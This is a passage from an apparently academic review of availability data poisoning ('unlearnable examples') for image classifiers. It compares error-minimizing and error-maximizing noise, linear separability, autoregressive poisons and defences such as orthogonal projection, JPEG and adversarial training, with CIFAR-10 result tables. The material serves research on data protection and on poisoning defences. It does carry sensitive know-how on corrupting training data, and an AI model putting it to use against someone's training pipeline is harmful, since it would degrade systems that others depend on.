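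They then compared two confusion maps. One shows which classes the surrogate assigns to the poisoned images, and the other shows which classes the victim assigns to clean test images. With class-targeted noise, the victim confuses exactly the classes that the poisoner paired. With untargeted noise, the two maps are still very similar, even though they come from different networks.

The confusions also indicate how heavily the victim relies on the noise. In a training picture of a dog with cat-directed noise, the visible dog and the faint cat patterns both predict the label "dog". A clean picture of a cat has a cat's shape, which appeared under the label "cat" in training, and a cat's faint patterns, which appeared under "dog". The victim classifies the picture as "dog", so the patterns must outweigh the shape.

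For a more direct test, Fowl and colleagues borrowed the relabelling trick from Ilyas and colleagues. They kept the poisoned images but replaced each label with the surrogate's prediction. Hard labels give only the most likely class, while soft labels give a probability for every class. These are the resulting clean test accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Training images | Labels | ResNet-18 | Range over five architectures |
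|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned CIFAR-10 | original | 6.25% | 6.11–10.98% |
| Poisoned CIFAR-10 | surrogate's, hard | 78.98% | 74.33–78.98% |
| Poisoned CIFAR-10 | surrogate's, soft | 75.69% | 69.46–75.88% |
| SVHN house numbers | surrogate's, hard | 30.19% | 30.19–40.71% |

Changing only the labels raises accuracy by more than 70 points. Labels from a trained network carry some information about its boundaries between classes, and a victim might learn from this alone, so the last row is a control. A network trained on house numbers labeled by the CIFAR-10 surrogate reaches 30% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is three times chance but far below the accuracy from the relabeled poisons.

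The control isn't perfect. House numbers look nothing like animals or trucks, so the surrogate's labels may be less informative on them than on CIFAR-10 pictures. An untargeted attack also probably pushes many pictures towards a class they already resemble, in which case their visible content helps to predict the new label. Ilyas and colleagues' fixed-map experiment avoids both problems because its labels depend only on the original class. Its 43.7% is therefore a more cautious estimate of what a network can learn from the noise alone, though their perturbations differed from those of Fowl and colleagues.

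In another experiment, Fowl and colleagues tested whether a network can learn to recognize cats without any pictures of cats. They made a class-targeted poison, labeled every image with its target class, and removed all the cat pictures. The trained network still recognized cats in clean images, having learned to do so from pictures of another class with cat-directed noise. If the noise followed the usual shift of three places along the list of classes, those pictures showed airplanes.

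The same network failed on frogs. The removed cat pictures had carried the frog-directed noise, so no remaining training image was labeled "frog". The network tended to classify clean frogs as trucks because the frog pictures in its training set were labeled "truck". So it had also learned the visible content of the pictures, and it used that content once the frog-directed noise was gone from the training set.

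The explanation doesn't cover every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran constructed some that don't exploit non-robust features, and that a network can't learn a useful classifier from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs". A poison made of bugs would presumably be weak, since it would contain no wrong-class features for the victim network to learn.

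The attack that recolours and warps images is harder to explain, because it fools other networks but makes a weak poison. Ilyas and colleagues found that the architectures that learn most from relabeled adversarial examples are also the easiest to fool with examples made on another network, which they attribute to shared features. If so, images from an attack that transfers this well should contain many wrong-class features. The poison may be weak because the attack pushed most images towards the same few classes, as Fowl and colleagues suspect of the weaker untargeted poisons.

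### What "nothing to learn" can mean

The phrase can't be literally true of a new network. The surrogate's loss may be close to zero, but the victim starts from random weights. If it gives each of ten classes a probability of about 10%, its loss on every image is about 2.30 (ln 10), with or without the noise.

The idea better describes what happens later in training. With the usual loss, the gradient on the correct class's score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives that class. This size is 0.9 at the start, but falls to 0.01 once the network has learned to predict the label from the noise and p has reached 0.99. The images then have very little influence on the weights. On this reading, the network does learn from the poisoned images, but it learns the noise.

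Huang and colleagues state their aim in much the same way, as "learning a strong correlation between the noise and the labels", but they apply this explanation only to class-wise noise. They argue that sample-wise noise has no explicit correlation with the label, and works because the network ignores images with low error. This is hard to accept at the start of training, when the network has no low-error images to ignore. Their premise is also doubtful, because Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, found that even a linear classifier can predict the class from sample-wise error-minimizing noise.

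In their trigger experiment, Huang and colleagues added a wrong class's error-minimizing pattern to clean test images, which steered the network's predictions. This suggests that the network learned something from the error-minimizing images. However, the noise has to cover about 80% of the training data to match the effect of error-maximizing noise at 20%.

The gradient helps explain this difference. At 20% coverage, a CIFAR-10 class still has about 4,000 clean pictures, enough to teach the network what dogs look like. A dog picture with error-minimizing noise is then easy to classify, so its loss is low and the resulting small gradient does little to teach the network the noise pattern. Error-maximizing noise causes a network with ordinary features to mistake the dog for something else, so the loss stays high until the network learns to associate the noise pattern with the label "dog" as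 well.

But class-wise random noise, which isn't optimized to lower a loss, also needs about 80% coverage. The experiment therefore shows that error-maximizing noise has an unusually strong effect in mixed data, not that error-minimizing noise has an unusually weak one. It tested only class-wise patterns, so sample-wise noise could behave differently.

Ye and colleagues found that the weights of networks trained on unlearnable examples changed more slowly and by smaller amounts than those of networks trained on clean images from the same initial weights. This is some evidence that networks learn the noise quickly and the gradients then shrink. The researchers' loss measurements also support this, except for those for the class-targeted error-maximizing poison.

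### Why the evidence is lopsided

Relabelling is the best test of the wrong-class explanation, but it has no counterpart for error-minimizing noise. The poisoner optimizes that noise towards the true label, so the surrogate's prediction almost always matches the true label. The sample-wise recipe stops only when the surrogate misclassifies fewer than 1% of the noisy images, so relabelling them with its predictions would change fewer than 1% of the labels.

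Confusion maps are also less informative, because the "nothing to learn" explanation predicts that a victim will make many mistakes but not which ones, as the wrong-class explanation does. When Huang and colleagues poisoned only the bird class, the network didn't start classifying other animals as birds, as it might have if the noise contained those animals' features. But the network also trained on clean, correctly labeled pictures of the other animals, which would have discouraged such mistakes.

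A fairer counterpart would be to add the noise computed for dogs to pictures of the other nine classes, label them all "dog", and test whether a network trained on them recognizes clean dogs. The network should fail if the noise is an arbitrary code, but it should succeed at least partly if the noise exaggerates real dog features, as hypocritical noise from a fully trained surrogate probably does.

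### Usable features in poisoned networks

A classifier such as a ResNet-18 consists of a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a final linear layer, which turns those numbers into class scores. To test both poisons the same way, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained a network on each for 60 epochs and saved a copy after every epoch. For each copy, they froze the feature extractor and trained a new final layer on 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, a tenth of the training set. If the new layer performs well on clean test images, the extractor must have kept useful information about them.

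Even a network with random weights produces features that are somewhat useful to a final layer, so the researchers included one as a baseline. The table gives the highest accuracy across all saved copies.

| Feature extractor trained on | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random weights) | 35.97% | 35.69% | 48.08% | 37.40% |
| Error-minimizing, sample-wise | 39.56% | 37.84% | 41.08% | 49.57% |
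| Error-minimizing, class-wise | 34.09% | 30.47% | 36.32% | 44.90% |
| Error-maximizing, class-targeted | 69.99% | 64.73% | 71.70% | 68.97% |

Networks trained on error-maximizing noise still learned a good deal about real objects. The ResNet-18's features kept improving throughout training, even while its accuracy with the original final layer was below chance. This helps to explain why the accuracy of such networks peaks early. When accuracy later falls, the network still has useful features, which a new final layer can use, but it mostly maps them to the wrong labels.

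Error-minimizing noise left the ResNet-18 with features that scored only 3.6 points above random ones, and part of that lead may come from choosing the best of 60 copies, since the baseline is a single network. GoogLeNet's features scored worse than random for both forms of the noise, by 7 and nearly 12 points. A network that had stopped learning would have kept its random features, so training on this noise must have replaced them with less useful ones, presumably detectors for the noise.

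The exception is ViT, a transformer that processes an image as a sequence of small patches. With sample-wise error-minimizing noise, its features score 12 points above the baseline, so it learned something from the images. The difference between the two poisons is still 19 points.

The two poisons rank the same way on other datasets. On SVHN, a ResNet-18 trained on the error-maximizing poison reaches 87.06% accuracy with a new final layer, compared with 26.76% for sample-wise error-minimizing noise and 32.05% for random weights. In the same order, the figures are 44.37%, 16.12% and 8.13% on CIFAR-100, and 20.22%, 8.44% and 3.64% on a hundred-class subset of ImageNet. Networks trained on error-minimizing noise beat random weights on these last two datasets, but only by about 8 and 5 points. On ImageNet, the error-minimizing noise had twice the pixel budget of the error-maximizing poison.

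High scores on this test don't always come from the poison's own features. Class-wise random noise contains no real features, yet a ResNet-18 trained on images poisoned with it reaches 66.79%. The network learns from the images in the first epochs, before it comes to rely on the noise, and its features then deteriorate. The steady improvement under error-maximizing noise is therefore better evidence for the wrong-class explanation than the 69.99% alone. The test still can't show whether features were learned from the noise or from the underlying images.

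*Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* estimates the mutual information between a network's features for clean images and for poisoned ones, meaning how much one reveals about the other. The estimate is 0.7122 for clean training, 0.6400 for error-minimizing noise and 0.5871 for error-maximizing noise. By this measure the error-maximizing poison disturbs the features more, although networks trained on it keep more that is useful. Both results can hold because a network can respond to a clean dog and a perturbed dog with very different features that are both meaningful. Low mutual information therefore doesn't show that the network has learned nothing about real objects.

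Sandoval-Segura and colleagues conclude that low test accuracy does not prove privacy, since a network trained on protected images may still contain usable information about them. This concern applies mainly to error-maximizing noise. However, a victim with 5,000 clean images has little to gain from using the poisoned features to build a classifier. In the partial-coverage experiments of Fowl and colleagues, a ResNet-18 trained on that many clean images alone reached 82.30% accuracy, about 12 points more than the best result from the poisoned features.

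## Whether both poisons are one kind of shortcut

Several researchers argue that a single mechanism explains both poisons, even though networks trained on error-maximizing noise keep many useful features and networks trained on error-minimizing noise mostly don't. They usually propose a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in clean test data.

"One mechanism" could mean that the two noises share a statistical property, that the two victim models behave the same way, or that the same defence removes both poisons. Each claim needs its own evidence, because noises that share a property could still affect a network differently.

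### Reading the class from the noise alone

The case for unity began with a simple test by Yu and colleagues. They took the noise from a poisoned CIFAR-10 without the pictures, gave each pattern the label of its image, and trained a linear model to predict that label. A linear model computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the pixel values and picks the class with the highest score. If it can classify every pattern correctly, the noise is linearly separable. They also tried a network with two layers, and report these training accuracies:

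| Training data | Linear model | Two-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 49.9% | 70.1% |
| Error-minimizing noise | 100% | 100% |
| Error-maximizing noise, class-targeted | 100% | 100% |
| Error-maximizing noise, untargeted | 91.5% | 99.9% |

A model with enough weights can memorize its training data, so high training accuracy alone is weak evidence that the noise is simple. But the linear model has only about 31,000 weights for 50,000 images and gets half of the clean images wrong, so the noise must be much simpler than the images.

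The surrogates could also have caused the result, because their ReLU activation function makes a network's output piecewise linear in its input. When Yu and colleagues replaced it with a smooth function, the linear model still fitted 92.7% of the untargeted noise and 100% of the other two kinds. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues later repeated the main test and also got 100% for error-minimizing and class-targeted noise.

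The figure for untargeted noise is probably lower because its targets vary. If the noise pushes some dog images towards "cat" and others towards "horse", the "dog" label covers several noise patterns, some of which also appear under other labels.

The two families therefore share a statistical property, linear separability, almost completely. Yu and colleagues go further and call it the "workhorse" of these attacks. Separability alone doesn't explain the attacks' strength, however, because equally separable noises do different amounts of damage. A linear model perfectly fits the noise from NTGA, from the 2019 method of Feng and colleagues and from the error-minimizing method, but the victim model's accuracy is 33.29%, 28.77% and 19.93% respectively.

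Separability could instead be a by-product of how poisoners compute the noise. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suggest that separable noise is an easy solution for an optimizer to find, whatever the loss.

### Separable noise without a network

Yu and colleagues tested whether separability is enough by using their synthetic noise, the random patches described earlier. A ResNet-18 trained on it reaches 13.54% accuracy on CIFAR-10, between the published scores for the two main families. The noise has an L2 norm of at most 1.30, compared with 1.74 for noise that uses the full 8/255 on every pixel value, so a larger budget doesn't explain its effectiveness.

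The result holds on other data. The same network's accuracy is 8.0% on SVHN, 9.0% on CIFAR-100 and 11.0% on a hundred-class subset of ImageNet. When the synthetic noise covers one CIFAR-10 class, accuracy on that class falls to 2.7%, almost the same as the 2.4% for error-minimizing noise.

This shows that linearly separable noise can be a strong poison even when it is made without a surrogate. It doesn't show that separability is what makes the two main families effective. Noise can contain both a separable code and real features of another class, and the relabelling experiments found such features in error-maximizing noise. A network trained on that noise might depend on the code, the features or both.

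Separable noise isn't always an effective poison. Yu and colleagues also generated synthetic noise by the same separable recipe but with a separate random value for every pixel instead of 8-by-8 patches. Accuracy stayed high when the victim trained on it with random crops and flips. A crop shifts the picture by a few pixels, which scrambles a pattern whose neighbouring values are unrelated but leaves most of an 8-by-8 patch in place.

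Random class-wise noise is another exception. Its ten patterns, one per class, are trivially separable. In the AR paper, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that such noise, at a length of 1, reduced a ResNet-18 to 18.45% accuracy and a DenseNet to 9.96%, but a VGG-19 still reached 81.98% and an EfficientNet 86.89%. So the noise also has to be easy for the particular victim model to pick up from an image.

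### A strong poison that a linear model can't read

The AR poison provides the opposite test, since its noise is simple but not linearly separable. Each class has its own rule for computing a pixel's noise from the eight values that precede it in a 3-by-3 window. The poisoner fills the first two rows and columns with random numbers, applies the rule across the rest of the image, crops off the starting values and scales the result.

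In one dimension, the rule for "dog" could be that each value equals twice the previous value minus the one before that, and the rule for "cat" could be that each value equals the one two places back. Starting from 1 and 2, the dog rule gives 1, 2, 3, 4 and the cat rule gives 1, 2, 1, 2. Starting from −1 and −2 changes the sign of every value.

No linear model can learn the classes reliably, because the random starting values are as likely to have one sign as the other. If a weighted sum gives a pattern the score s, it gives the same pattern with its signs reversed the score −s. The threshold would therefore have to be negative for both dog patterns to score above it, and positive for both cat patterns to score below it. The class depends on how neighbouring values relate to each other, not on the values themselves.

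A small convolutional network can check that relation directly. In the example, a filter that doubles the previous value, then subtracts the value before it and the current value, gives zero everywhere on dog noise. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues built a three-layer network from ten such filters, one per class, and set all its weights by hand. The network picks the class whose filter responds least. Without any training, it correctly classified all 5,000 patterns in each class.

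In their 2023 paper, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues fitted a linear model to AR noise and got only 39.58% training accuracy, compared with 53.88% on clean images. Yet in the AR paper's own comparison, AR is stronger than both main families, reducing a ResNet-18's test accuracy to 11.75%. AR is also much more effective than either family against ViT, a transformer, which reaches 19.66% test accuracy with AR noise and about 41% with either error-maximizing or error-minimizing noise.

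AR is therefore a counterexample to the claim that every strong poison needs linearly separable noise. But it can't show how the two main families work, because it belongs to neither and both produce separable noise. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues propose replacing "linearly separable" with "simple", which covers all the poisons but is harder to test, because a pattern that is simple for a convolutional network may not be simple for another kind of model.

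### Telling the two noises apart

If a simple classifier could distinguish error-minimizing from error-maximizing noise, that might be evidence against a common mechanism. The AR paper says that a single linear layer was enough to do this and attributes the finding to *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks Are Shortcuts*, which appears to be an earlier title of the paper by Yu and colleagues.

In the main experiments of the published version of that paper, Yu and colleagues fit a separate linear model to the noise from each attack. Each model predicts the class of the image, such as "dog", rather than the kind of attack, so the claim is probably a misreading unless the earlier version contained another test.

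Such a classifier may well be possible for noise from deep surrogates, since the two noises seem to differ in frequency. It would be impossible without the labels for the linear surrogate in the two-pixel example, because both poisoners produce the same two patterns. But even a successful classifier wouldn't settle the question, because two noises can look different and still serve as a code for the label.

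### Projecting the linear code away

A better test is to remove the separable part of the noise and see whether the victim recovers. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues devised a defence called orthogonal projection that attempts this:

1. Train a linear model on the poisoned images for 20 epochs. Its weights form one pattern per class, which should resemble the noise if the noise is the easiest way to predict the label.
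2. Convert the ten patterns into ten perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the same space, written q₁ to q₁₀.
3. Subtract from each image x whatever lies along those directions: x − Σₖ (qₖ·x) qₖ.
4. Train the victim on the resulting images.

A two-pixel example with one direction, q = (0.6, 0.8), shows the effect. The picture (5, 0) has an overlap of 5 × 0.6 = 3 with q, so subtracting 3q leaves (3.2, −2.4). If the poisoner adds q as noise, the picture becomes (5.6, 0.8) and the overlap rises to 4, so subtracting 4q leaves the same (3.2, −2.4). The subtraction removes any noise along q, but also the part of the original picture in that direction.

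The table shows clean test accuracy before and after projection:

| Training data | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ViT, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 94.37% → 90.16% | 84.99% → 74.14% | 74.14% → 26.78% |
| Error-minimizing, class-wise | 14.49% → 89.98% | 12.19% → 76.01% | 1.72% → 41.83% |
| Error-minimizing, sample-wise | 24.56% → 65.17% | 25.39% → 60.15% | 8.11% → 28.44% |
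| Error-maximizing, class-targeted | 7.96% → 14.74% | 31.33% → 41.49% | 5.93% → 25.24% |
| Synthetic | 25.75% → 87.99% | 29.40% → 74.77% | — |
| AR | 13.77% → 13.03% | 17.13% → 35.11% | — |

On CIFAR-10, projection removes almost all of the effect of class-wise error-minimizing noise and of synthetic noise. It restores 41 points of accuracy against sample-wise error-minimizing noise on a ResNet-18, but only 7 against class-targeted noise, even though a linear model can classify both kinds of noise perfectly.

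The difference probably arises in the first step, where the linear model is trained on whole images rather than on the noise alone. It fits 100% of the images with error-minimizing noise but only 62.40% of those with class-targeted noise, not much more than the 53.94% for clean images. The weights it learns from the class-targeted poison also look like those it learns from clean data. Projection then removes the wrong directions and leaves most of the poison in place.

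Noise can be separable by class on its own but hard to detect once added to pictures, if the pictures vary a lot in the same direction. Suppose the noise shifts one class by +1 and another by −1 along some direction. If the pictures vary along it with a standard deviation of 5, a linear model using that direction classifies about 58% of them correctly. With a standard deviation of 0.25, it classifies practically all of them correctly. Error-minimizing noise may lie mostly in directions where pictures vary little. Class-targeted noise imitates features of real pictures, so it probably lies in directions where they vary more.

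This explanation doesn't cover every poison. A linear model fits just 31.48% of the images with NTGA noise, yet projection raises the victim's accuracy on that poison from 40.78% to 82.21%.

The two families are also much closer on CIFAR-100, at 28.44% and 25.24%. Projection does so much damage there that even clean data gives only 26.78%, probably because the linear model finds real class features in clean pictures and the projection removes them. Class-wise noise gives better results than clean data, presumably because the linear model learns the noise instead, so the projection leaves more of the picture intact.

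Researchers have the clean images, so they could make the comparison fairer by computing the ten directions from the noise itself and projecting those directions out of the poisoned images. If a model trained on the error-maximizing poison then recovered its accuracy, the separable part of the noise would be responsible for the damage. If it didn't, the rest of the noise would be enough to poison the model.

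### How the two victims behave

A network that has learned to read the label from the noise should predict the noise's label even when the noise is added to a different image. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* tests this by adding each image's noise to another image chosen at random. The paper lists error-minimizing noise, synthetic noise, NTGA and AR among the poisons whose victims do well on this test, but it doesn't list class-targeted noise.

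However, this difference doesn't cleanly separate the two families. When noise from REM, the robust variant of error-minimizing noise, is moved to other images, victim models predict the noise's class only about 18% of the time. REM trains its surrogate adversarially, so the objective alone doesn't determine whether noise still signals its class on a different image.

The two victims also learn at different speeds. The same paper measures the cosine similarity between the average weight gradient on a batch of clean images and the average weight gradient on their poisoned versions. A value of 1 means the two gradients would change the network in the same direction, and 0 means the directions are unrelated.

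| Epoch | Error-minimizing | Error-maximizing, class-targeted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.649 | 0.623 |
| 1 | −0.117 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.999 |
| 3 | 0.234 | 0.936 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.055 |
| 10 | −0.001 | −0.017 |

The two gradients have little in common after one epoch with error-minimizing noise, but with class-targeted noise they stay almost identical for three epochs, as if the noise weren't there, and then separate. This fits the early accuracy peak of networks trained on error-maximizing noise. By the tenth epoch, the similarity is close to zero for both poisons.

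### Two newer accounts of a common mechanism

*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* argues that poisons make a deep network behave more like a linear model, which is too limited to learn what objects look like. The paper estimates linearity by attacking trained networks with FGSM, a single-step attack that works best when a network is nearly linear around each image. It treats a larger drop in accuracy as a sign of linearity.

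The networks in this test trained on a mixture of clean and poisoned images. The next table shows how many more percentage points of accuracy they lose to an FGSM attack of size 1/255 than networks trained on only the clean images.

| Share poisoned | Error-minimizing | Error-maximizing, class-targeted |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.1 | 0.9 |
| 30% | 5.1 | −0.1 |
| 50% | 13.4 | 25.4 |
| 70% | 19.4 | 21.0 |
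| 90% | 32.0 | 32.0 |

Both poisons make the victim more vulnerable once they cover half the data, and at 90% their effects are the same size. The paper says all the methods substantially increase vulnerability at 30%, but its figures show no increase for the class-targeted poison there. The missing increase at 30% may be chance, since the extra drop is 6.1 points at 20% and 20.2 points at 40%.

Vulnerability is weak evidence of linearity. Training on a poison teaches a network to react strongly to faint patterns, which makes it easy to disturb with other faint patterns, whether it is linear or not. A more direct test would measure how much the network's gradient changes from one image to the next, because in a linear model it doesn't change at all. The paper reports that gradients became larger with PIL, its own poison, but this indicates greater sensitivity rather than linearity.

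Linearity also can't explain the full loss of accuracy. The paper notes that a linear classifier reaches around 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while both main poisons can push a ResNet-18 below 25%. Even if the victim becomes linear, it must also learn the wrong weights, and the two poisons might cause that in different ways.

The paper also finds that the gradients of different clean images from the same class are more similar in networks trained on either kind of poison. Their average similarity is 0.15 in a network trained on clean data, 0.32 after error-minimizing noise and 0.37 after class-targeted noise. The paper takes this as a sign that poisoned networks capture less variety within a class. But these networks also misclassify most clean images, and images misclassified in the same way tend to produce similar gradients, so the higher similarity may be a result of the failure rather than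 its cause.

*Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* instead proposes that poisons work by reducing the mutual information between a network's features for clean and poisoned images. It estimates that both families reduce it, error-minimizing noise by 10% and error-maximizing noise by 18%. The MI-UE poison, which the paper derives from this idea, is very strong.

Still, a poison that only renamed the classes could lower accuracy to zero without reducing mutual information, because mutual information doesn't change when one set of features is renamed one-to-one. The measured drop for error-maximizing noise suggests that it does more than rename classes, but the estimate doesn't show what else it does.

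In *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, Zhang and colleagues give a still broader account. They argue that all protective noise works because networks rely on faint image statistics that people don't notice. This is true of both poisons, but also of noise that hides a face from a recognition system, so it doesn't explain why training on either poison fails.

### Removal by the same defence

The table below compares defences against the two main poisons and against synthetic noise, the clearest example of a linear shortcut. All figures are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Those for adversarial training come from Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, and the rest come from *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*.

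| Defence | Clean images | Synthetic | Error-minimizing | Error-maximizing, class-targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 87.16% | 86.18% | 85.64% | 85.32% |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 83.90% | 79.34% | 80.94% | 83.14% |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 89.43% | 33.10% | 51.58% | 72.21% |
| Grayscale | 88.84% | 82.79% | 89.15% | 19.38% |

Adversarial training and heavy JPEG compression work against every poison in the table, but this is weak evidence that the poisons share a mechanism. Adversarial training's guarantee covers any noise within the radius, and JPEG at quality 10 discards so much detail that few faint patterns of any kind could survive.

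Defences that remove only one of the poisons are more informative about whether both are the same kind of shortcut. Grayscale and orthogonal projection work far better against error-minimizing noise than against class-targeted noise on CIFAR-10. They also work well against synthetic noise. The grayscale result mainly shows where the noise lies in the image, but projection removes the features most useful to a linear model for predicting the label, which are closer to what the shortcut account describes.

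The synthetic poison also resembles error-minimizing noise in its effect on the victim network. In the earlier test, a network trained on synthetic noise reached 43.31% accuracy with a new final layer, close to the 40% for sample-wise error-minimizing noise and far below the 70% for class-targeted noise. The experiment that Yu and colleagues designed to explain both families therefore models error-minimizing noise well but error-maximizing noise much less well.
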